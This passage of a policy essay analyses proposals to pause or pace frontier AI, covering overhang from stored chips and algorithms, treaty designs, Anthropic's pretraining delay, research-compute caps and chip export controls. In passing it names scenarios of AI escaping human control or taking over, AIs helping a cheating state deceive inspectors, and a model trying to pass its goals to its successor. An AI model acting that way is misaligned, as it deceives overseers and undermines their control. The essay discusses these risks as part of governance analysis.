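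Their institute has drafted a treaty along these lines, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models were trained with more computation than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

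The clauses have quite different effects on what builds up during the halt:

| Clause | Effect on accumulation |
|---|---|
| No training runs above 10^24 operations | Blocks the use of new chips and methods, but doesn't stop them from piling up |
| Approval for runs above 10^22 | Restricts larger experiments, which slows algorithmic research |
| Limits on research that leads toward superintelligence | Slows algorithms directly |
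| Tracking of all new AI chips and monitoring of their use | Lets chips accumulate, but where inspectors can see them |
| No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites | Makes secret training slow |
| Ends when superintelligence is safe to build | Gives developers no date to prepare for, but lets chips build up for a long time |

The limit on unmonitored chips is stricter than it may look. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would take roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations.

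But the training cap alone would not limit AI capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data would make a model trained at the limit more and more capable. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, a permitted run two years into the agreement would match a run of 10^26 operations today. If it grew threefold a year, the permitted run would match one nine times its size today. The draft therefore also restricts research.

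How much that clause adds to the delay depends on how much it slows algorithmic progress. The earlier calculation covered a three-year pause in which chips improve at their recent rate and companies keep buying more of them to run existing models, with spending growing 1.7-fold a year. With algorithms improving at full speed, the net delay was only seven to nine months. If the research limits halved the speed of algorithmic progress, the net delay would be about 17 months by the same method. If they stopped it completely, the net delay would be 24 to 28 months. Developers would still recover the other eight to twelve months, entirely because of the chips that the agreement lets companies make and use.

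Restrictions on research are probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher with an idea doesn't need the space or power that a data centre does. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible and cite the limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. They also admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. They estimate that an agreement with fewer members would end sooner. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

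### Idle chips as dry tinder

The AI Futures Project has proposed a slowdown that accumulates chips on purpose. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the group published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay but doesn't predict it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* that it was still worth recommending the right course to people who would probably ignore it.

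Under the plan, called Plan A, countries declare what computers they have and the whole world stops training new models, according to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the scenario. After a long negotiation, training resumes under rules that make companies publish their algorithms. AI then improves slowly. Most of the progress comes from more computing power, because the world keeps building chips but the deal forbids AI systems from rapidly improving AI software.

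One advantage is that developers could use very large models that reason in text people can read and check, instead of smaller ones that reason in a form nobody can read. Another is that a hidden project with 100,000 processors would matter little beside enormous legal data centres, whereas it might matter a lot if everyone else had dismantled theirs.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledged that international agreements can produce "dry tinder", such as large amounts of compute that nobody is using to improve AI. If an agreement broke down, this compute could lead to a very fast takeoff. The group was less worried about national rules, which it expects to provide at most a year or so of extra time.

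The phrase had appeared a month earlier in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which put numbers on the danger. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, about five times as fast. So the two hundredfold increases each multiply the speed by 25:

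| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

The last row extrapolates a long way. A factor of five for each tenfold change roughly matches the modelled effect of removing 90% of a company's chips, but nobody knows whether it holds over four tenfold changes in a row. It might not, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many chips there are, and training a model takes time. The 2033 result of two weeks relies on less extrapolation, and would already leave governments almost no time to react.

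The unused software adds to this. Plan A would let companies keep studying algorithms, while an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately, and many countries would have enough chips to do so by the late 2030s.

This makes the agreement less stable. A government that suspects a rival of preparing to cheat has a reason to cheat first, because the race might be won in a week. Forethought adds that how serious the problem is depends on what one expects to happen without a deal. Making an intelligence explosion a hundred times faster changes little for someone who thinks it is 99% likely to kill everyone. But the stored chips could cause an explosion that a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented.

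### Destroying compute when a deal fails

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the principle as making progress reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, countries destroy the computing power they have built since it began. In the version Forethought describes, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese weapons, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China puts its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If one side cheats, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the cheater's data centres.

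In the simple model's terms, this is an attempt to have a release without a store. The two countries would fall back on the computers they owned before the deal, which the plan lets them keep in "cold storage". The United States would have 80% of the world's total in cold storage, and China 8%.

Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall but sees three weaknesses in it. Inspectors would have to detect cheating almost at once, because after several days the intelligence explosion might already be over. That would be especially hard if the cheater had millions of expert-level AIs looking for ways to deceive them. The other side would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheater could defend them or smuggle out its new models. It would also have to be willing to destroy them, which is the weakness that worries Forethought most.

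Nuclear deterrence is an unhelpful comparison. A country refrains from a nuclear attack because it knows the victim would strike back. Under Plan A, if the United States cheated, China would have to strike first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear war would therefore discourage China from enforcing the deal. China would also come out relatively weaker, going from about half of America's computing power to a tenth. To prevent a quick rebuild, both sides would have to destroy not only data centres but also chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

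Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval, though few governments would want an AI system to have orders to bomb their factories. It also suggests reversing the plan by banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Less would then be destroyed if the deal failed. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, and the resulting models might be harder to understand. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but would begin by freezing hardware, because it is much easier to allow more chips later than to persuade people to destroy the ones they have.

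I think the more basic limitation is that nobody can destroy an algorithm once it has been published. Even if compute destruction worked perfectly, the race would restart with the old computers and ten years of published research.

### What a pause freezes and how it is lifted

The proposals differ both in what they hold back and in how they end:

| Design | What it holds back | What can keep growing | How it ends |
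|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training runs larger than GPT-4's | Chips, algorithms and spending | After at least six months |
| New York's order | Permits for large data centres | Algorithms, chips, and building elsewhere | After up to a year |
| Texas's freeze | Grid approvals for data centres | Algorithms, chips, and building elsewhere | When the state finishes an audit |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and much research | Chips, under monitoring | When superintelligence is safe to build |
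| AI 2040 | Rapid improvement of software by AI | Chips and published research | Gradually, by 2040, or in compute destruction |
| Forethought's alternative | New chips and chip factories | Software, at a controlled speed | Gradually |

New York and Texas already restrict new data centres. New York's governor ordered a pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. In August 2026, Texas froze grid-connection approvals for data centres until it completes an audit, as Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports. Neither measure limits AI training. Companies can build in other states, and since a large data centre takes a year or more to finish, most of any shortage would appear after the measures end.

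A fixed end date is the easiest to prepare for. Britain laid down two battleships the day after its treaties expired, and AI companies could likewise have their training plans ready. The AI Futures Project notes that even a rule forcing companies to use all their compute for outside customers might not prevent such preparation, because they could generate training data beforehand and save it. But the pause might be extended past that date. In a July poll that Truth on the Market cites, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, so a politician who let a moratorium lapse might lose votes at the next election.

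If a pause ends when a condition is met, developers can't plan for a particular day. The choice of condition also largely determines which of the feared endings is more likely, since an audit will probably finish but proof that superintelligence is safe may never come. Some conditions depend on what others do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by one developer that ends if others don't join it. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research immediately and negotiate with China. The US would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely could. Either pause could be short, leaving little time to save anything up. But if a pause ended because talks had failed, the rivalry would give each side the most reason to use whatever it had saved.

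Leicht expects politics to produce a worse design than any of these. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres in 2026, and he thinks the coalition behind it would settle for a national ban and leave the treaty for later, which would push capital and talent abroad. The bill would partly address this by banning exports of advanced American chips to countries without similar protections, according to a summary quoted in a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*. Leicht answers that supply chains can move over time and that many chips are already abroad. If he is right, the pause would end for the world as soon as another country caught up, regardless of the end date in the American law.

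A ceiling that rises gradually is the most direct way to prevent a surge. In the earlier example, developers came out of a two-year pause with one year of stored progress and advanced at three times normal speed for six months. If a regulator instead raised the ceiling so that AI advanced at one and a half times normal speed, developers would take two years to use up the stored progress. In both cases, they would end up one year behind. If the ceiling rose only at normal speed, they would stay two years behind and never use the stored progress.

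That last option gives the longest delay, and it requires the regulator to keep enforcing the ceiling for as long as the unused chips and methods remain valuable. Companies would know exactly how much faster they could go, and so would every government that wondered whether its rivals were still obeying the rule. If the ceiling failed, they could all speed up at once.

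## Safety thresholds and delays by AI companies

Several AI companies have set ceilings for themselves. Each company raises its ceiling when it has safeguards that match what its models can do, rather than on a schedule.

### How a threshold policy works

A threshold policy names a dangerous ability, a test for whether a model is close to having it, and the safeguards a company needs before it goes further. Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy* of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model reached the next level too early, Anthropic would stop training more capable models until the safeguards for that level were ready.

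The policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The tests were meant to give warning while the dangerous ability was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. A developer that came out of a long pause with a hundred times as much effective compute would pass three of these test points in a single run, and would have to be willing to interrupt the run each time.

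OpenAI adopted a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Later versions made stopping depend more on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if it stopped while less careful companies continued. It now promises to delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

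Some thresholds concern the speed of AI progress itself. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy included a threshold that would be met if AI advanced as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024, whether the company had observed such a year or only projected it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the American public, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A threshold that a forecast can trigger takes effect earlier than one that requires a measurement. This gives the company more time to stop, but the threshold is also easier to dispute.

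### Stopping early or stopping late

The first threshold policies came out six months after the open letter that asked for an immediate pause, and many people saw them as the alternative. A conditional pause stops a developer only if its model fails a test, whereas an unconditional pause stops everybody on a chosen date. Supporters of conditional pauses argued that people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. They also argued that companies would have a reason to invest in safeguards, because safeguards would let them continue. Some campaigners for an immediate halt objected that the policies made continued scaling look acceptable.

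Paul Christiano, a supporter of threshold policies, wrote about the overhang problem in October 2023. He headed the Alignment Research Center at the time, and its evaluation team had helped develop the policies. He thought a global, well-enforced pause would reduce risk more than any company policy, provided it also covered computing hardware. He was much less sure about a pause that covered only large training runs in Western countries. If chip production continued, he thought, such a pause could lead to faster catch-up growth later, with more hardware available and developers in more permissive countries in the lead.

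Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if everyone shared his views on the risks, the world would simultaneously pause work on more capable AI, the building of hardware for large training runs, and algorithmic research that contributes to larger or better models. In the worked calculation, this would bring c, the share of input growth that continues, close to zero. Karnofsky was also unsure whether a partial pause would be good. Both men therefore accepted the accumulation argument against a narrow pause but not against a broad one.

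In the same autumn, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford, published a scheme called *coordinated pausing* by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development.
3. It notifies the other developers, who pause related work too.
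4. They analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

When one company finds a danger, all of them could stop work voluntarily, under an agreement, through a shared auditor, or because a law requires it. An agreement among competitors to stop work may break antitrust law. If the scheme works, the company that finds the danger doesn't lose its position, since its rivals stop too. But every developer then accumulates unused inputs over the same period, and all the developers restart at about the same time.

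Waiting until a model fails a safety test before pausing avoids building up an overhang in the meantime, because developers use new chips and methods as they arrive. An early pause loses this advantage in exchange for time that may have little value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for that reason, though he now wants to slow down.

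The disadvantage of waiting for a safety threshold to trigger a pause is that the pause begins when progress is fastest. At the ordinary rate of growth, a six-month pause on the largest training runs, like the one the 2023 letter called for, lets about a threefold increase in effective compute build up. If AI has doubled the speed of progress by the time the threshold is reached, and the models already in use keep working on better methods throughout the pause, the increase is tenfold. To keep it to threefold, the pause would have to be half as long or also stop much of the research.

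A late stop also has less effect if it targets hardware, as the modelled freezes on compute growth showed. In its August proposals for American regulation, the AI Futures Project described the trade-off in terms of *takeoff*, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Slowing down early mostly postpones the start of takeoff and lengthens takeoff itself by less. Whether that is good depends on when the danger is greatest. The group's members disagreed about whether aggressive slowing should have started already, but were confident that it should start no later than the automation of coding.

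A plan to stop later may also fail. The government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI has automated coding until it has already passed more dangerous milestones.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it didn't

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic planned to use the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay.

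Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable.

Customers kept their access to the existing models, and smaller-scale research continued. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) to alignment and related work. If those employees stay there, Anthropic's research could be slowed for longer than the delay itself, because missed experiments are harder to make up than a postponed training run.

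Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on a copy of the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause, but neither reader had evidence.

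Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see its caution. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

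### Two or three days out of six weeks

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much each of Anthropic's steps would delay later milestones. The model starts from a forecast of how much compute AI companies will have. Researchers use that compute for experiments that lead to better algorithms, and the compute and algorithms produce more capable AI. The AI then does a growing share of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, which speeds up further research.

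The estimates below are medians of wide distributions. The first row is for the six-week postponement Anthropic announced. The second assumes that the 14-day wait stays in place throughout takeoff. The third generously assumes that, from January 2027, the longer wait Amodei wants in law applies to every small improvement in a model.

| Restraint | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
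|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed once, by six weeks | 2–3 days for "dangerous capabilities" | (same estimate) |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

A delay of two to three days from the 42-day postponement means a catch-up share of 93% to 95%. Lifland suspects that two to three days is a slight underestimate, but even if the true delay were much longer, at six days, Anthropic would make up 86% of the postponement.

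This is because the postponement stopped only one use of inputs that kept growing. In the model, compute grows by about 180% a year, so a training run that starts six weeks late can use about 13% more of it. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the methods will also be about 30% more efficient by then. In the meantime, Anthropic can use the chips reserved for pretraining to run experiments or further train its existing models. The estimate is for a late training run with all other research continuing, so it excludes any effect of moving staff.

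### Why a waiting period lasts longer

A waiting period slows the feedback loop itself. The research that the new model would have done during the wait still has to be done afterward, so every later model is delayed too.

A simple model shows how these losses add up. Suppose the speed of research, v, would grow at a rate r because each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. With a wait of length L, researchers always work with AI from L days ago:

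v′(t) = r × v(t − L)

With a wait of length L, the speed of research grows at a lower rate k, where k = r × e^(−kL) and r is the growth rate without a wait. For short waits, the net delay in reaching a given speed is roughly L times the natural logarithm of the speed-up. If research doubled in speed every six months without a wait, it would be 16 times as fast after two years. A 14-day wait would delay that point by about 38 days, and a 60-day wait by about five months.

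This is also why the delays in the table are longer for the second milestone, when AI has sped up research more. The delay there is about two waiting periods, which corresponds to a roughly sevenfold speed-up. If AI never speeds up research much, a waiting period delays almost nothing. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose the rule.

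The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop building such systems altogether, made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude would come before AI escaped human control, and multiplied six by 14 days to get a total delay of 84 days. He deliberately chose generous assumptions, including that no progress happens and no overhang builds up during the waits. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half as long because research in fact continues with the previous model.

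Little unused progress would build up during a short wait. If Anthropic dropped the rule, it could immediately use a new model at most 14 days earlier than the rule would have allowed, and progress would then return to its normal speed. But under a nine-month wait, which the AI Futures Project suggested in August, developers could have several much better models ready to use on the day the rule ended.

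*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes that a company file a hash (a short code that identifies the exact file) of each new version of a model with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The proposal lets training continue during the wait, partly because stopping it would create an algorithmic overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

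These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI gets better at choosing experiments but improves more slowly at judging whether the results matter in the real world. In this variant, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the original assumption. That 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table. Both models also treat the growth of compute as fixed, so they leave out any effect of a restraint on revenue or investment. This omission matters little for a six-week postponement, but the effect of a restraint that made companies lose customers would last longer than the models suggest.

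### A cap on research compute

The largest estimated delay is from a cap on the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), another AI Futures Project proposal, roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In its illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on safety and other research that doesn't advance capabilities. Under a cap, the company would move most of its capabilities research compute to customers and safety.

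The cap delays AI for longer than postponing a training run does, because it reduces experiments and training every day it is in force. A company that runs only a quarter of its experiments doesn't find most of the improvements that the others would have led to. A company that postpones a training run still does the research, and then only has to start the run.

But under a cap, the company would still have a lot of chips serving customers, which it could quickly return to research. If research's share of its compute went from 15% back to 64%, its research compute would rise more than fourfold, and by the equations for a company that gets lost compute back, progress would at first be about four times as fast as the day before. Serving customers would also bring in money for more chips. Larsen and Dean think the year gained would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments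 to use it to prepare a more durable agreement. If governments didn't, the end of the cap would cause a more serious speedup than the end of Anthropic's postponement.

A percentage cap also weakens as companies grow. If a company's total compute grows by 180% a year, 15% of it will equal the 64% that the company originally used for research after about 17 months. From then on, the company can do at least as much research as before the cap, though still much less than it would have done without one. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, among other options, a stricter limit of 10% of what companies spent on compute at the end of 2026. A limit fixed at that level would not grow with the company, but the gap between the compute it owned and the compute it could use for research would widen every year.

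Someone also has to check how companies use their compute. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, a company would log every job on its processors, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Such a record would have shown whether Anthropic really changed its plans in November. Classifying the jobs is the hard part, because much safety research also makes models more useful. Larsen and Dean would count as capabilities research any work that improves capabilities at all, and they admit that many cases would be borderline.

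The AI Futures Project favours pausing, and the one-year estimate is for a rule it designed. The order of the estimates is more believable than the numbers, because it follows from what each restraint allows to continue and the simple model gives the same order.

### Risk-based rules or compute caps

Amodei prefers to tie the pace of AI to risk, by blocking the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. His essay proposes that companies complete risk assessments before training or using a new frontier model, and that the government be able to block either. Larsen, Dean and Westover would rather limit inputs now. Their disagreement with Amodei is partly about timing, since a risk-based rule might not slow anyone down until a model looks dangerous.

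The AI Futures Project itself makes the best case for risk-based rules. In August, it said its best guess at the ideal form of regulation was a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors. A company would have to make a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that it can keep operating without causing a catastrophe. Such a rule slows development when the risk is high, whereas a constant cap gains most of its extra time early, while AI is still relatively weak. Each extra month is worth more in the late stages, because AI systems can then help with safety research.

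A safety case can change how companies build AI as well as how fast. A company that catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor needs to stop using that model, but a 15% cap doesn't require it to. A limit on risk would give companies a reason to choose a design that was ten times less efficient but easier to monitor.

To illustrate such a limit, the group supposed that racing through takeoff in 18 months would carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Split among three companies, the 40% risk would allow each about 1% a month. (By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.) The 1% figure assumes that the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. If the rule stretched it to 30 months, each company's limit would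 have to fall to about 0.6% a month to keep the same total. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the time grows.

Westover's main objection is that nobody knows how to measure risk this well. There is no convincing way, even in theory, to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve models. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval. Westover compares planning to stop at the threshold to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, because the brakes may work less well than expected even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

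A rule about dangerous models also doesn't cover dangers that arise before anyone builds one. For example, spies could steal algorithms from a company that had obeyed every rule and give them to a less careful developer. Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, because making it requires no sacrifice today. A company that gives up research compute now shows rivals that its commitment is serious.

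Compute caps avoid much of this. Auditors can count processor hours, and the same percentage applies to every company, so a government would find it harder to use the rule against a company it dislikes. Westover also accepts that risk-based rules could instead stop development for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary get ahead. A cap's downsides are more predictable because research never stops completely.

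The two positions within the AI Futures Project are compatible. In August, the group said risk-based rules needed more preparation and could be hard to carry out well, and in November, Westover argued that companies and governments shouldn't wait for them. The disagreement with Amodei, which is harder to resolve, depends on whether outside assessors with access to a company's staff and systems could stop a training run to which the company had committed billions of dollars. Anthropic has started working with such assessors, but they have no power to block anything.

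OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed combining the two. Developers would agree on common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not train models that predict text better than the limits allow until researchers could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good, but not as good as other methods. Pachocki himself noted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining. A developer could also game the measure, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

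In overhang terms, this is the riskiest of the proposals if it stands alone. It stops pretraining from improving, lets chips and algorithms accumulate, and ends when researchers reach a milestone that nobody can date. Combining it with a cap on research compute would slow the growth of algorithms, and a ceiling that came down in small steps would spread out the release. (Lower perplexity means a better model.)

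These details matter because "pacing" is still loosely defined. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) opposes a pause but supports choosing how fast AI develops. He warns that nobody has settled how to do this, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if they have to act in a hurry. Anthropic's postponement shows that a pacing measure can easily become a small halt followed by nearly full catch-up.

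### Whether a leader that stops loses its lead

The other common objection to a company's pause is that its rivals won't pause. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety measures take money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. According to the post, if the leaders stopped now, the companies behind them would catch up, and all of them would then take more risks.

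Amodei accepts part of this. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But if the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the delay would set Anthropic back only two or three days in reaching the most dangerous capabilities. Critics contradict themselves if they say both that the delay achieves nothing because Anthropic will catch up and that Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead. Anthropic could still lose six weeks of sales if its next product comes out six weeks late while research continues almost as before.

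The concern is stronger for a real halt. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the announcement explained why a worried company might keep going. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping then makes a good outcome less likely unless others follow. If a joint pause would raise the chance to 95%, stopping permanently is worthwhile only if the others are more than 57% likely to join.

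The conditional pause that Irving defends has much lower stakes, because the company can start training again. Until then, it would move staff from frontier training runs, and perhaps from smaller capabilities research, to alignment and products. If, for illustration, the lost time lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 75% instead of 60%, the pause is worthwhile when there is more than a 25% chance that the others join. Being able to catch up afterwards is therefore an advantage for this kind of pause. Irving also warns that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

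Others want AI companies to stop even if their rivals continue. Mowshowitz (2026) defends this position, known as SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He writes that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The catch-up argument has less force against SURA because its supporters hope mainly to change what governments and the public do, and they accept that a company that stopped would lose its lead.

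The opposite plan is to use the lead at the end. As Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that care about alignment race to build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they pause, work on making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin objects that each side in such a race thinks it is the good one, so the plan leads everybody to speed up. A conditional pause of this kind also comes as late as possible, when the accumulation problem is at its worst.

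The plan also requires the company to have a lead over its rivals, which it may not have. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is in effect following this plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. If AI had made research eight times as fast by then, a month's lead would represent eight months of progress at the old speed, but rivals with similar AI would still cover it in about a month, so the leader would gain no extra time.

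Amodei writes that his company can do more to pull others towards better safety practices when it is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. If so, a company that gives up part of its lead loses less influence than the plan assumes, and also slows the rivals that had been following it.

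The same effect may protect the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that this lead was about four to eight months, but that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms, and during a halt they would have nothing new to copy. A national pause would therefore be somewhat less damaging to the leader's position than a pause by one company, because most of a company's American rivals are close behind it and can do their own frontier research.

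In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. If AI systems do more and more of the research, a country with nine times the compute can run many more of them, so it could slow down for a while and still move faster later. On this view, a government could accept a slowdown because it could speed up afterwards. The argument fails if the advantage in chips shrinks during the slowdown, an objection Parrack lists under failing export controls.

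## Chip export controls and China's AI industry

America's advantage in chips depends partly on its export controls. Because the controls restrain only Chinese developers, critics worry about how China will react, rather than about resources accumulating during a slowdown. The shortage could make Chinese companies build a chip industry they would not otherwise have needed, and in principle leave China further ahead than if it had kept buying American chips.

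### Huang's argument and Anthropic's reply

The best-known critic of export controls is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang wrote, in remarks prepared for Congress in December 2026, that banning all chip sales would push China to ramp up its own industry. He argues that selling Nvidia chips in China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would leave Chinese chipmakers a large home market to themselves, giving them the money and experience to improve and later compete with American companies abroad. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits. Nvidia has a large financial interest in these sales, since Huang has put the Chinese market for AI at $50 billion.

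Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the opposite case. China started its industrial programmes for chips, including Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund, years before the controls. Anthropic writes that Chinese chipmakers are still stuck despite that money, and that the gap in computing power seems to be widening. It expects that tighter controls, together with measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has an interest too, because the controls limit the chips available to its Chinese competitors.

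The best testimony that the controls work comes from Chinese executives. One, from a large cloud company, called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. This testimony is fairly credible because people who want the controls lifted would do better to say that the controls don't work.

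Huang and Anthropic could both be right, because Huang's prediction is about the Chinese chip industry and Anthropic cares most about Chinese AI models. A shortage could speed up chipmaking and still hold back AI for years, until the new chips made up for the ones China couldn't buy.

### Controls that tightened and loosened

The controls have changed direction several times. The main steps since 2022 are these:

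| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences for advanced AI chips and restricts chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | It adds the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules | Tighter |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing | Tighter on paper |
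| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce that rule | Looser |
| During 2025 | It halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then lets them resume | Both |
| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials start to review H200 licences case by case | Looser |
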